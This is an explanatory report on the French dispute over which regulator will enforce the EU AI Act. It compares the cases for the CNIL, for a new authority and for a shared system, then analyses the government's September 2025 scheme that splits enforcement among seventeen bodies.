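# The dispute over which French regulator would enforce the EU AI Act

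## What the AI Act requires each country to decide

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk and lets each member state choose the national bodies that enforce those rules. In France, the data protection authority, the CNIL, sought that role, but in September 2025 the government proposed dividing it among about seventeen existing bodies, with the economy ministry's consumer watchdog, the DGCCRF, coordinating operations. The draft proposal required a law, which Parliament had not passed by mid-2026.

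The dispute is over the role of market surveillance authority. In EU product law, this is a public body that checks goods already on sale, such as toys or lifts, and takes unsafe ones off the market. The AI Act applies the same system to software.

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 5 bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, and Article 50 imposes disclosure duties on some uses, including chatbots and deepfakes.

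### What a market surveillance authority can do

A case may start with a complaint, which any person or organisation can file, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. It may also start with a report from the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must report a serious incident with a high-risk system within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

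Suppose a rejected candidate complains that a program for sorting job applications, which falls under Annex III, marks down older people. The authority can demand the provider's technical documentation and the data sets used to train and test the program, through a remote connection if necessary. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, allows access to source code only on a reasoned request and on two conditions: the authority needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it has already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

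If the authority finds a breach, Article 79 requires it to order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if sectoral law sets a shorter limit. If the company does too little in that time, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the system on the national market.

Article 99 also sets maximum fines. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives the two highest: €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Misleading an authority that has asked for information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%, according to Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties*, which predates the 2026 amendments. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small one. Each member state must write its own penalty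 rules within these limits, so a French regulator needs French legislation before it can fine anyone under the Act.

### Four other kinds of body

It is easy to confuse the market surveillance authority with its neighbours, partly because one institution can hold several of these titles at once.

A notifying authority approves and monitors the "notified bodies", the independent assessors that certify certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.

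The single point of contact is one of the country's market surveillance authorities, with the extra task of dealing with the public, the Commission and other member states. *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, a 2025 study of national plans, notes that the Act barely defines the job. Amendments in 2026 made the role more specific. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the Commission supervises can now ask the Commission to look into it, but must send the request through the contact point. The Commission has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it will not.

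Article 77 covers bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality or data protection law, in relation to the use of Annex III systems. They can obtain the documentation that the AI Act requires companies to keep and, if it does not settle the matter, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. They cannot order a system off the market under the Act. The original text gave them a direct right to the documents. Since the 2026 amendments, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company where necessary. France named the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman. The CNIL can therefore obtain documentation on Annex III systems even where another body is in charge of them.

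The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The Commission can fine providers of these models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The amended Article 75 also makes the Office the sole supervisor of AI within very large online platforms and search engines, and of many applications built on general-purpose models when the same company or group makes both the model and the application. Exceptions for these applications include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide.

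A good deal of the AI Act's enforcement is outside national control. The European Commission oversees the French developer Mistral AI's compliance for its models, whatever France decides. A national authority still oversees employers that use another company's chatbot.

### The deadline and the calendar

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and adopt penalty rules, and most were late. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* reported that 13 countries, including France, had announced nothing and that 21 had yet to submit an implementing law. The Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that misses the deadline.

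The EU then postponed the high-risk obligations through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. In recital 40 of *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026), the French text in the Official Journal, the European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that governments had to name.

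The original dates below come from the CNIL's *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024). The current dates come from the amended law, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Same |
| General-purpose models, national authorities, penalties | 2 August 2025 | Same |
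| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Same, with four more months for existing generators of synthetic content to mark their output |
| New ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadline for naming authorities did not change. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, national enforcement of the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules on staff training in AI began on 2 August 2026. A country without a designated authority therefore already has a gap in enforcing these rules, while deciding who inspects recruitment software becomes urgent only at the end of 2027.

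### How much the Act leaves open

Article 70 lets each member state decide how many authorities to designate and of what type. The current wording, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. A state may give both roles to a single body or divide them among many.

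All of these authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Governments have not read this as excluding government departments. In April 2026 the Commission's list of contact points named Ireland's Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Latvia had put forward its consumer protection centre, Italy its cybersecurity agency, Lithuania its communications regulator and Luxembourg, subject to final adoption, its data protection commission. France therefore had precedents elsewhere in the EU for choosing either a consumer body or a data protection authority.

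The Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise in AI and data, personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards. Few existing regulators can cover all of these fields with their own staff. This is probably one reason the 14 national plans public by July 2025 tended to split market surveillance among several existing institutions.

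Article 74 narrows the choice for some high-risk systems. For most Annex I products, the regulator that already oversees the product also oversees the AI in it, so in France the medicines agency, the ANSM, is responsible for AI in medical devices. For banks, insurers and other regulated financial firms, the financial supervisor oversees the AI if it is directly connected with the financial service. A state can depart from either default "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination. The DGCCRF and DGE (2025) broadly kept to both defaults in their chart of the French draft.

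Article 74(8) sets a different rule for three areas of Annex III: law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes, which include elections. It covers every system listed under those areas, as well as biometric systems when they are used in those fields. For all of these, a member state must designate either its data protection authority or "any other authority designated pursuant to the same conditions" as Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU law on data protection in policing and criminal justice. Those articles require the authority to be completely independent, with members who take no instructions from anyone, a transparent appointment procedure, fixed terms of at least four years, and a separate budget and staff.

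The "or" lets a state create or choose another body that is just as independent, so the paragraph does not quite guarantee the CNIL a minimum role. The CNIL itself was careful on this point in 2024, when it wrote only that Article 74 mentions data protection authorities in connection with a large number of high-risk systems. Still, the CNIL had a very strong default position, since it already met the conditions and any rival would have had to show that it did too. The paragraph also bars market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity.

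Article 74 names no authority for many uses of AI, including in schools, recruitment and management, critical infrastructure, access to public benefits, and biometrics outside policing, borders, justice and elections. It also names none for the Article 5 prohibitions or the Article 50 transparency duties, because its special assignments concern only high-risk systems. A French government could give all of this to the CNIL, a ministry or a new agency without breaching Article 74.

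### The four French bodies

The CNIL (Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés), created in 1978, is an independent administrative authority, meaning that it is a state body whose members take no instructions from the government. It enforces the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Some of this work overlaps with the AI Act. For example, the CNIL penalised the building of facial recognition databases from scraped images before the Act banned the practice.

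The CNIL keeps its GDPR powers whichever regulator enforces the AI Act. A program that sorts CVs handles personal data, so the CNIL can regulate its use of that data. An AI system that helps run a power plant may handle none, in which case the CNIL would have no role unless the French legislature gave it one.

Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online communication, is also independent of the government. Its interest in the AI Act mainly concerns elections and manipulated or synthetic content.

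The DGCCRF is the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, and it answers to the minister. Its investigators check products and commercial practices for safety, fraud and unfair treatment of consumers, so it already does market surveillance in the ordinary sense. The DGE (Direction générale des entreprises), which runs industrial and digital policy, is part of the same ministry and also answers to the minister.

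Neither directorate can currently meet the conditions of Article 74(8), because a minister can instruct both. For the rest of the Act, authorities only have to meet the looser conditions of Article 70, which Ireland evidently thought a minister could meet.

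## The arguments for the CNIL, for a new authority and for sharing the role

Between 2022 and 2024, several official bodies published advice on who should supervise AI. Most favoured the CNIL. One advisory commission wanted an independent authority for AI, and two senior officials at the economy ministry concluded that no existing body was the obvious leader. None recommended the DGCCRF as coordinator, the role the government proposed for it in 2025.

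### The case for the CNIL

The fullest argument for the CNIL came from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on law. At the Prime Minister's request, it studied the use of AI in public services. The study, *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (August 2022), recommended that a "transformed" CNIL become the national supervisor of AI.

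The Conseil d’État’s main reason for favouring the CNIL was that its work would overlap with enforcement of the AI Act. Many AI systems process personal data, so the organisations responsible already answer to the CNIL. If another body enforced the AI Act, those organisations would have to deal with two regulators, which might interpret the rules differently and punish the same conduct twice. The Conseil d’État accepted that the AI Act and data protection law have different aims and that double penalties would be lawful. It still thought France should avoid them where possible, and that one institution could best reconcile the two laws. It also noted that the European Commission wanted the EU institutions’ own data protection supervisor to oversee their AI.

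Under this plan, the Conseil d’État wanted the CNIL to lead a network in which the regulators of telecoms, energy, transport, finance, gambling and broadcasting would help supervise AI in their own fields. A sector regulator might also accredit notified bodies or propose penalties. The plan most favourable to the CNIL therefore already shared out a good deal of the work, and it differs from the government's 2025 draft mainly in which body is at the centre.

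The job has also shrunk since then. The Commission's 2021 proposal gave each country one "national supervisory authority", which would normally handle market surveillance, oversee the notified bodies and represent the country in Brussels. The CNIL's chair, Marie-Laure Denis, observed in *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination* (2024) that by January 2024 the draft Act seemed to keep only a lighter version of that office, the single point of contact.

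Two members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament, also chose the CNIL in report no. 2207, filed for the law committee on 14 February 2024. *Rapport d’information sur les défis de l’intelligence artificielle générative* (Pradal and Rambaud, 2024) recommended turning the CNIL into a "High Authority" for data protection and the control of generative AI, in coordination with Arcom. The explanatory text refers to AI in general, but the numbered recommendation covers only generative AI. Pradal and Rambaud argued that personal data matter at every stage, from training a model to using its output, and that only the CNIL had the expertise to check such models against the GDPR. They also reported that, apart from the CNIL, the public bodies they consulted showed little enthusiasm and had barely begun to think about the subject.

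This supports the CNIL's candidacy less than it seems to. The CNIL has to check models against the GDPR whoever enforces the AI Act, and the Commission, not a national authority, supervises the models behind most generative AI. Recruitment software would have been a better example, because it processes a lot of personal data and a French authority must apply the AI Act to it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, made a broader claim in its *Déclaration 3/2024* of 16 July 2024, four days after the Act's publication. It recommended that governments choose data protection authorities for the policing, border and justice systems where the Act already gives them a strong position. It also asked governments to consider them for the rest of Annex III, especially where a system could affect people's rights over their data.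 It excluded sectors where the Act itself names the supervisor, such as finance, and did not ask for data protection authorities to supervise the regulated products in Annex I.

The EDPB also recommended its own members as the single points of contact. It reasoned that they would qualify as market surveillance authorities, but the DGCCRF would too. The better argument is that companies could take questions about both the AI Act and data protection law to one place.

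### What the CNIL asked for

The CNIL's own statements were more modest. In September 2023, Denis (2023) repeated the argument about overlap before the law committee and concluded that the CNIL should have "an important role" in regulating AI systems (*Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*).

Denis was more specific in January 2024, in written answers to the same committee before her reappointment. She was certain only that the CNIL would apply the GDPR to AI and explain how it fits with the AI Act. The CNIL might also coordinate the national authorities, a choice she left to the government and Parliament. It might supervise certain systems itself, notably biometrics and those that serve core state functions. She expected many other authorities to be involved and assumed existing regulators would handle products such as toys and lifts.

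After Denis was reappointed, the CNIL listed among her priorities the regulation of AI and participation in the "shared governance" of the EU's digital laws. In December 2025, three months after the government published its draft, she told the law committee that the CNIL should become the authority for most high-risk sectors, alone or with another regulator. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025), she spoke of what the CNIL would do "if Parliament designates us".

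The CNIL was therefore seeking a leading part, but Denis did not ask for sole charge in any of these statements. The wording may understate what the CNIL hoped for, since a chair who needs Parliament's approval has reasons to be tactful. Still, other people made the larger claims on its behalf.

The CNIL's preparations were more ambitious than its language suggested. In January 2023 it announced an AI department of five analysts, lawyers and engineers, and in May it published an action plan. It opened a "sandbox", a programme of close legal and technical advice, for AI projects in public services. It also chose three digital companies for extended support, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. By September 2025 its organisation chart included a Directorate for Technologies, Innovation and Artificial Intelligence (CNIL, 2025).

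Denis also pointed to the Netherlands, which set up a department inside its data protection authority to coordinate the oversight of algorithms, but kept it structurally separate from the staff who enforce the GDPR. France could have copied this to reassure anyone who feared that the CNIL would treat every AI question as a privacy question.

### The case for a new authority

The Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes (CSNP), an advisory commission on digital and postal policy, held hearings on AI under its chair, the deputy Mireille Clapot. Its *Avis n° 2024-01 du 17 janvier 2024* recommended an independent national authority for AI. The French verb *instituer* ("to establish") suggests a new body, but the recommendation does not quite rule out giving the job to an existing one.

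The CSNP gave almost no reasons. It said that an existing independent authority could coordinate the others, as Arcom does under a recent law on online services, or France could create a new one. It reported that the main supporters of a new authority feared the CNIL would otherwise become too powerful in AI regulation, but it did not name them or explain what they thought the CNIL would do. They were probably worried about innovation, since the CSNP warned in the same opinion against rules that penalise French researchers and companies, and complained that the GDPR had left the largest technology firms with the data and the advantage.

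A better argument for a new body is that no existing regulator had all the necessary skills. A new body could hire for everything the Act covers from the start, and it would not have a reputation built on privacy enforcement.

The Conseil d'État considered creating a new authority in 2022 and called it perfectly feasible, but not the best choice. A new authority would need its own support staff and would add another institution to a crowded field. Companies would also still answer to the CNIL on personal data, so fear of its strictness is a rather weak reason for creating a second regulator.

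The final Act made a new authority even less attractive. Existing regulators keep oversight of most Annex I products and much of finance by default, so a new authority would start with only the rest. France would also have had about eighteen months, from the CSNP's opinion to the August 2025 deadline, to pass a law, appoint a board and recruit scarce specialists. The CSNP offered no budget or staffing plan.

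### The case for sharing

The main official analysis of a shared system is *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique* (de Mercey and Ravier, 2023). Two engineers at the Conseil général de l'économie, the economy ministry's advisory and inspection body, submitted it to the ministers for the economy and digital affairs in March 2023. They were not asked to recommend who should enforce each EU law, because ministries were settling that among themselves, but they added some thoughts on AI.

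De Mercey and Ravier argued that AI regulation would fail unless sector regulators took up the subject, as experience with cybersecurity suggested. A specialist in medical devices or banking understands what the software is supposed to do and what happens when it goes wrong. But the proposed regulation involved dozens of authorities, which risked "extreme fragmentation", so they thought a single entry point was indispensable. At a minimum, it would inform companies and direct them to the right regulator. It might also receive requests for regulatory sandboxes.

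De Mercey and Ravier saw "no natural leader" for enforcing the AI Act. The work required an understanding of ethics, law and economics, as well as technical skill in data processing, security and the robustness of AI systems, and no organisation had all of these. They suggested that France could consider a new authority, or a forum where regulators and centres of expertise would coordinate their work.

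Their report gives a British example of such cooperation, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Founded in 2020, it brings together the UK's competition, data protection, media and financial regulators under a yearly work programme. This arrangement costs little and leaves every regulator's powers intact, but it is weak for the same reason. If the CNIL and another regulator disagreed about the same recruitment program, a forum could bring them together to discuss it, but neither would have to give way.

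De Mercey and Ravier wrote that France gave such powers to whichever body already did similar work, or to whichever simply won a power struggle, and they thought this method had reached its limits. They were writing from inside the economy ministry, which would later propose one of its own directorates as coordinator.

Surprisingly, the CNIL gave the best defence of dividing the work by sector. In the December 2025 hearing, the deputy Guillaume Kasbarian asked who would do what among some twenty bodies. Denis replied that the complexity was not surprising, because the Act regulates products, and separate authorities already oversee medicines and toys. Her explanation, which was not the government's, works well for Annex I but less well for much of Annex III, because schools and recruitment have no existing product-safety inspector to oversee the software.

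### How the arguments hold up

The EDPB stressed independence, arguing that its members could supervise AI effectively because nobody can give them instructions. Most of the Act requires less independence than this. The Conseil d’État read the 2021 proposal as allowing even a ministry department to be the national authority. De Mercey and Ravier objected on more political grounds that, although a regulator may need independence, elected politicians should set its main objectives. They wanted any AI authority to account for its results, including whether safe and trustworthy AI was spreading.

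Independence matters most when the state uses the system. A directorate under the economy minister has no obvious conflict of interest when it inspects a private recruiter's software, but its position is more awkward when the software helps decide who receives a state benefit or which pupils a public school admits. Article 74(8), with its strict conditions, covers neither case. This was a strong argument for the CNIL, and its supporters could have emphasized it more.

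The CNIL had a head start in one kind of expertise, checking how systems handle personal data. Denis explained in 2023 that inspectors examining a chatbot such as ChatGPT would have to check whether the application tells users what happens to their data, whether people whose data went into the training set can have them corrected or deleted, and how anyone can exercise such rights over the trained model. The last is the hardest, because correcting a fact inside the model would mean retraining it completely, so a developer might have to add a module that corrects the errors instead.

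These technical questions are serious, but they all concern personal data. The AI Act also covers accuracy and robustness, and the Conseil d'État itself acknowledged that a system can decide crucial matters without processing any personal data. None of the CNIL's supporters claimed that it had experience of product safety, where the DGCCRF has an obvious advantage. They proposed that the CNIL coordinate the network and that the specialists supply the expertise it lacked. That is reasonable, but a consumer watchdog coordinating the network could equally draw on the CNIL's knowledge of data and rights.

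The Conseil d'État, the CNIL's most important supporter, also shared the complaint about innovation. It reported that public bodies had described the CNIL as sometimes stepping in too late and too rigidly, which risked delaying or even ending projects. It wanted more people from the world of innovation on the CNIL's board, and it wanted most of the new money to go to advice rather than inspections and penalties. Its press release, *S'engager dans l'intelligence artificielle pour un meilleur service public* (2022), presented the reform as a way to make one body responsible for both fundamental rights and innovation.

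De Mercey and Ravier heard a similar view about supervising companies that broker data, a role that both the CNIL and the telecoms regulator, Arcep, wanted. After interviews, particularly with business representatives, the two engineers judged Arcep better at encouraging innovation and competition, though they thought neither regulator had all the skills needed. This evidence concerns the regulators' reputations, not the AI Act, and comes partly from companies with an interest in lenient regulation.

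The CNIL could point to its record in reply. Denis reported that its sandbox had supported 12 organisations since 2021 and given lighter help to 17 more. Pradal and Rambaud praised its assistance to AI developers but asked for more of it. In December 2025 Denis rejected the idea that regulation had caused Europe's lag in AI. She said that most of the new rules did not yet apply and that Europe had only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 50% for the United States. She may well be right, but her argument defends regulation in general and does not show that the CNIL would regulate AI better than another body.

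Money was probably the CNIL's biggest problem. The Conseil d'État had made its recommendation conditional on an immediate and massive investment in the CNIL's capacity, and noted that the regulator had received only 25 extra posts in 2022. The EDPB likewise warned that new tasks would require more people and funds. The CNIL grew from 200 full-time posts when Denis arrived in 2019 to 288 at the start of 2024. But Denis told the law committee in December 2025 that the budget had been stable since 2024 and staff numbers had changed little, while several new EU laws had added to the CNIL's work. Complaints reached nearly 18,000 in 2024 and rose by another 28% in 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

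So France had not met the condition that the CNIL's strongest supporters attached to their advice. This counts against giving the CNIL the whole role immediately, but it is a weak argument for the alternatives. A new authority would cost more to set up. A shared system can use existing inspectors, but each regulator would need people who understand AI, and de Mercey and Ravier expected existing staff to need new skills in several areas.

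Everyone wanted to limit the number of regulators each company deals with, but the best way to do so depends on the company. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs already deals with the CNIL, so giving the CNIL the AI Act as well would leave the firm with one main regulator instead of two. The same choice would give a maker of medical scanners an AI regulator on top of its existing medical one. The Conseil d’État recognised this and welcomed the plan to assess AI in regulated products through the procedures that already apply to those products.

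This favours sector regulators for Annex I and the CNIL for the uses in Annex III that depend on personal data, but it does not settle who should coordinate them. De Mercey and Ravier needed only an office that could direct a company to the right regulator, which the DGCCRF could do as well as the CNIL. The EDPB wanted a contact that would also supervise many of the sensitive systems itself, which made the CNIL the more natural choice.

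## How the September 2025 scheme divides the work

On 9 September 2025 the economy ministry published a chart of its plan, which was subject to Parliament's approval. Bossi Malafosse (2025), in *AI Regulation*, quotes the DGE's explanation that supervision would fall to "administrations, agencies and authorities with sectoral competence or relevance". The bodies that already inspect a product would also inspect the AI in it, and the CNIL would supervise most of the sensitive uses. The chart names seventeen market surveillance authorities, nine of them inside ministries. In 2022 the Conseil d'État had also wanted help from the regulators of telecoms, energy, transport and gambling, but the chart includes none of them.

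### Prohibited practices

The chart covers the eight practices that Article 5 originally banned. The CNIL would police five of them alone:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- identifying people remotely in real time for law enforcement

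It would share a sixth, social scoring, with the DGCCRF. The DGCCRF and Arcom would share the other two: manipulative or subliminal techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age, disability or poverty.

This division mostly follows what each body already does. The CNIL has dealt with the scraping of facial images under the GDPR, and manipulation resembles the unfair commercial practices that the DGCCRF investigates.

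The scheme does not include the newest prohibition, a ban on sexual deepfakes, which Wery (2026), in *IA*, lists among the changes in the deal that the EU reached in May 2026. The government would have to add it. The DGCCRF and Arcom seem the obvious choice to enforce the ban, since they would already handle the labelling of deepfakes, but the CNIL could reasonably argue that a fake nude image of a real person is personal data.

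### Transparency duties

The chart lists five entries for Article 50. The DGCCRF and Arcom share three of them: telling people they are dealing with an AI system, marking synthetic content, and labelling deepfakes. The CNIL alone would check that people know when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Arcom alone would oversee the labelling of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a publisher takes responsibility for it, so it would rarely affect most newspapers.

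The chart does not divide the shared entries any further. A shop's chatbot would presumably go to the DGCCRF, and a political deepfake on a video platform to Arcom. A deepfake of a celebrity recommending an investment on the same platform could go to either regulator.

Arcom's *Convention de cooperation pour la mise en oeuvre du reglement* (2024) is an agreement between Arcom, the DGCCRF and the CNIL on enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The three bodies could write a similar agreement for the AI Act.

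### Regulated products

The chart lists twelve kinds of Annex I product, and the CNIL oversees none of them. The chart omits cars, aircraft and trains because the AI Act leaves them largely to their own safety laws.

| Product | Proposed authority |
| --- | --- |
| Toys | DGCCRF |
| Machinery; personal protective equipment | Labour directorate, agriculture ministry's general secretariat and DGCCRF |
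| Medical devices; in vitro diagnostic devices | ANSM (medicines agency) and DGCCRF |
| Radio equipment | ANFR (national frequency agency) and DGCCRF |
| Pressure equipment | Risk prevention directorate and DGCCRF |
| Gas appliances; equipment for explosive atmospheres | Risk prevention directorate |
| Lifts | Housing and planning directorate |
| Cableways | Transport directorate |
| Pleasure boats and jet skis | Maritime affairs directorate |

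AI in these products is high-risk only if it meets two conditions, which Arcep, the telecoms regulator, summarises in its opinion on the draft bill, *Avis n° 2025-1765* (2025). The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product must require an outside body's assessment before it goes on sale.

The opinion also shows how a shared entry would work in law. Article 23-4 of the draft would let the DGCCRF's investigators, along with customs and tax officers, look for breaches of the AI Act in high-risk radio equipment. It would also make the ANFR a market surveillance authority for the same equipment. Arcep found the DGCCRF's new powers coherent and thought the ANFR's would complement that agency's existing work, because both bodies already check radio equipment. That is a sensible reason for using them, but the arrangement would leave two bodies with power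 over the same device and neither clearly in the lead.

### Sensitive uses

Annex III has eight areas. The chart uses nine rows because it separates justice from democratic processes.

| Use | Proposed authority |
| --- | --- |
| Biometrics | CNIL |
| Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials of the economy and ecological transition ministries |
| Education and vocational training | CNIL for education, DGCCRF for vocational training |
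| Employment and management of workers | CNIL |
| Essential private and public services | ACPR (banking and insurance supervisor) for financial institutions' financial services, CNIL for the rest |
| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Migration and border control | CNIL |
| Justice | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes for systems that judicial authorities use, CNIL for the rest |
| Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |

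The CNIL therefore has a role in every area except critical infrastructure. This is partly because Article 74(8) made it the default for policing, borders, justice and elections. But the government also chose the CNIL for schools and public benefits, which it could have given to a ministry. A directorate under a minister would have been in the most awkward position in those two areas, so on this point the draft largely gives the CNIL's supporters what they should have wanted.

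The scheme would put critical infrastructure under officials who answer to ministers, rather than under the CNIL. This category of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The officials know the security of these networks much better than the CNIL does, and the software may process no personal data. But in no other part of Annex III would the inspector be as close to the government, and the state owns the main electricity producer, EDF.

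The CNIL has a role in education, but vocational training is an exception, probably because the DGCCRF already pursues fraudulent training providers.

For justice, the government chose the highest administrative court, the highest ordinary court and the national audit court, presumably each for its own branch. This choice respects the rule that market surveillance must not interfere with judges. However, none of the three is a product inspector, and judges would in effect supervise the software their own courts use. It is also unclear whether a court meets Article 74(8)'s conditions for an alternative to the CNIL.

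### Counting the entries

*EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from the website AI-Regulation.com, counts 15 entries for the CNIL, 14 for the DGCCRF, 7 for Arcom and between one and three for each of the other authorities. The day after publication, *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law* (Bertuzzi, 2025) likewise described a decentralised system with a prominent role for the CNIL.

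The CNIL has sole responsibility for far more entries than the DGCCRF, although their totals are almost equal. The CNIL handles ten of its entries alone. Three more are divided so that it handles a separate part of each, as with schools and training centres, and it shares only social scoring and democratic processes. The DGCCRF handles only toys alone, plus its part of the divided entry on vocational training, and shares the other twelve. Arcom shares six of its seven.

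The entries also differ greatly in scope. Cableways are one entry and employment is another, though employment covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of staff across the whole economy. Nobody knows yet how many complaints each entry would produce.

The balance between the three regulators also depends on timing, because the high-risk rules apply later. The CNIL appears in seven of the thirteen entries for prohibitions and transparency duties, and the DGCCRF and Arcom in six each. If the scheme had been law in August 2026, the three would have started with a similar number of entries, and the CNIL would have gained its large lead only once the Annex III rules applied.

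### Coordination and shared expertise

Two directorates of the economy ministry would coordinate the seventeen authorities. The DGE would handle strategy and represent France on the European AI Board, where member states advise the Commission on applying the Act. It would also host the single liaison office, which under existing EU product law presents the common position of a country's market surveillance authorities.

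The DGCCRF would coordinate operations as the single point of contact. It would also represent the French authorities in the Board's subgroup on market surveillance, where national inspectors compare cases and methods.

The CNIL would do much of the inspecting, while the ministry would represent France. The EDPB had wanted data protection authorities to do both. After the 2026 amendments, the CNIL would also have to send its requests for Commission investigations through the DGCCRF.

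The DGCCRF coordinates the other authorities, but the chart gives it no power to settle a disagreement between two of them. It is hard to see how a directorate under a minister could have that power over independent bodies such as the CNIL, Arcom or the courts. The DGCCRF could convene the authorities, propose a common interpretation and pass on files. A dispute they could not resolve would probably go to court.

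All the authorities could get technical help from ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, the state's team of experts in digital regulation. The two bodies would help with checks, for example by testing a system's security or examining how a model behaves on different groups of people, but would not decide cases. *EU AI Act Implementation* presents this as a way to deal with scarce talent and small budgets, because every authority would have the same access to specialists.

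Borrowing specialists from ANSSI and PEReN makes good sense for a body like the transport directorate, which has one entry in the chart and little reason to hire its own AI team. But the chart has no staffing or funding figures, and both ANSSI and PEReN have other work. Borrowed specialists may also not meet the Act's requirement for permanent expert staff.

### Four cases

The recruitment program that marks down older candidates would fall to the CNIL, which alone is responsible for employment. The CNIL would demand the training data and order the provider to correct the program, without needing the agreement of any other market surveillance authority. It could also check the employer's use of the candidates' data under the GDPR. If a candidate complained to the DGCCRF, the single point of contact, the DGCCRF would only need to forward the complaint to the CNIL. The main exception is that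 the AI Office in Brussels would normally handle a program whose maker also built the general-purpose model behind it.

Apprenticeships are harder to divide, because an applicant may need both an employer and a place at a training centre. If the employer and the centre used the same program, the CNIL would oversee its use for hiring and the DGCCRF its use for admissions. If the two regulators disagreed about whether the program discriminates, its provider could face two different orders.

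The ACPR, which already supervises banks, would enforce the AI Act for their credit-scoring systems. The CNIL would keep its GDPR powers over the same systems, and the two regulators could easily clash over testing for bias. The AI Act expects developers to look for bias, which may require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that data protection law normally forbids them to use. The Act allows this use only under strict conditions, which the ACPR and the CNIL would have to interpret in the same way. A phone company that scored its own customers would avoid the problem, since it is not a financial institution and would answer to the CNIL under both laws.

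The talking toy is the most complicated of the four. Toys belong to the DGCCRF, but the toy entry applies only if the AI meets the high-risk test, and manufacturers can assess many toys themselves. Other entries may apply anyway:

- If the toy connects by radio and its AI is high-risk under the radio rules, the ANFR shares the case.
- Because it talks to people, the DGCCRF and Arcom share the duty to disclose that it is an AI system.
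- If it exploits a child's trust in a way that causes serious harm, the same two share the prohibition.

The CNIL would also handle recordings of the child's voice under the GDPR. Whether the toy needs a disclosure at all is likely to be disputed, since the Act waives it when the use of AI is obvious. The DGCCRF and Arcom would have to decide together whether it is obvious to a six-year-old. The DGCCRF appears in every AI Act entry here, so it would be the company's one constant contact.

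The division is much simpler for emotion recognition at work. Article 5 bans an employer from, for example, analysing the voices of call-centre staff to see who is irritated, except for medical or safety reasons, and the CNIL alone enforces the ban. If the employer claims the safety exception, the system becomes a high-risk biometric system, which the CNIL also oversees, along with the duty to inform the staff. Another authority would be involved only if the system were also a regulated product, such as a medical device.

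### Is it too complicated?

Outside commentators mostly found the scheme complicated. *EU AI Act Implementation* calls it "complex" because of the number of authorities and shared responsibilities, and says tasks should be clearly divided to prevent duplication. Goodwin's *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, warns that authorities may interpret the same requirements differently, much as de Mercey and Ravier had feared in 2023. The firm expects companies that work in several sectors to have the most trouble, and it expects delays while each authority learns about AI. It also sees advantages in the authorities' knowledge of their industries and in having the DGCCRF as a single contact.

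The total of seventeen authorities is a poor measure of the problem, since a lift manufacturer, for example, will never deal with the maritime affairs directorate. The number of authorities one company faces matters more, as does how often two of them have power over the same system. The shared entries are therefore a bigger weakness than the length of the list, especially the five that the DGCCRF and Arcom share on manipulation, vulnerability and transparency, which national authorities would have to enforce first.

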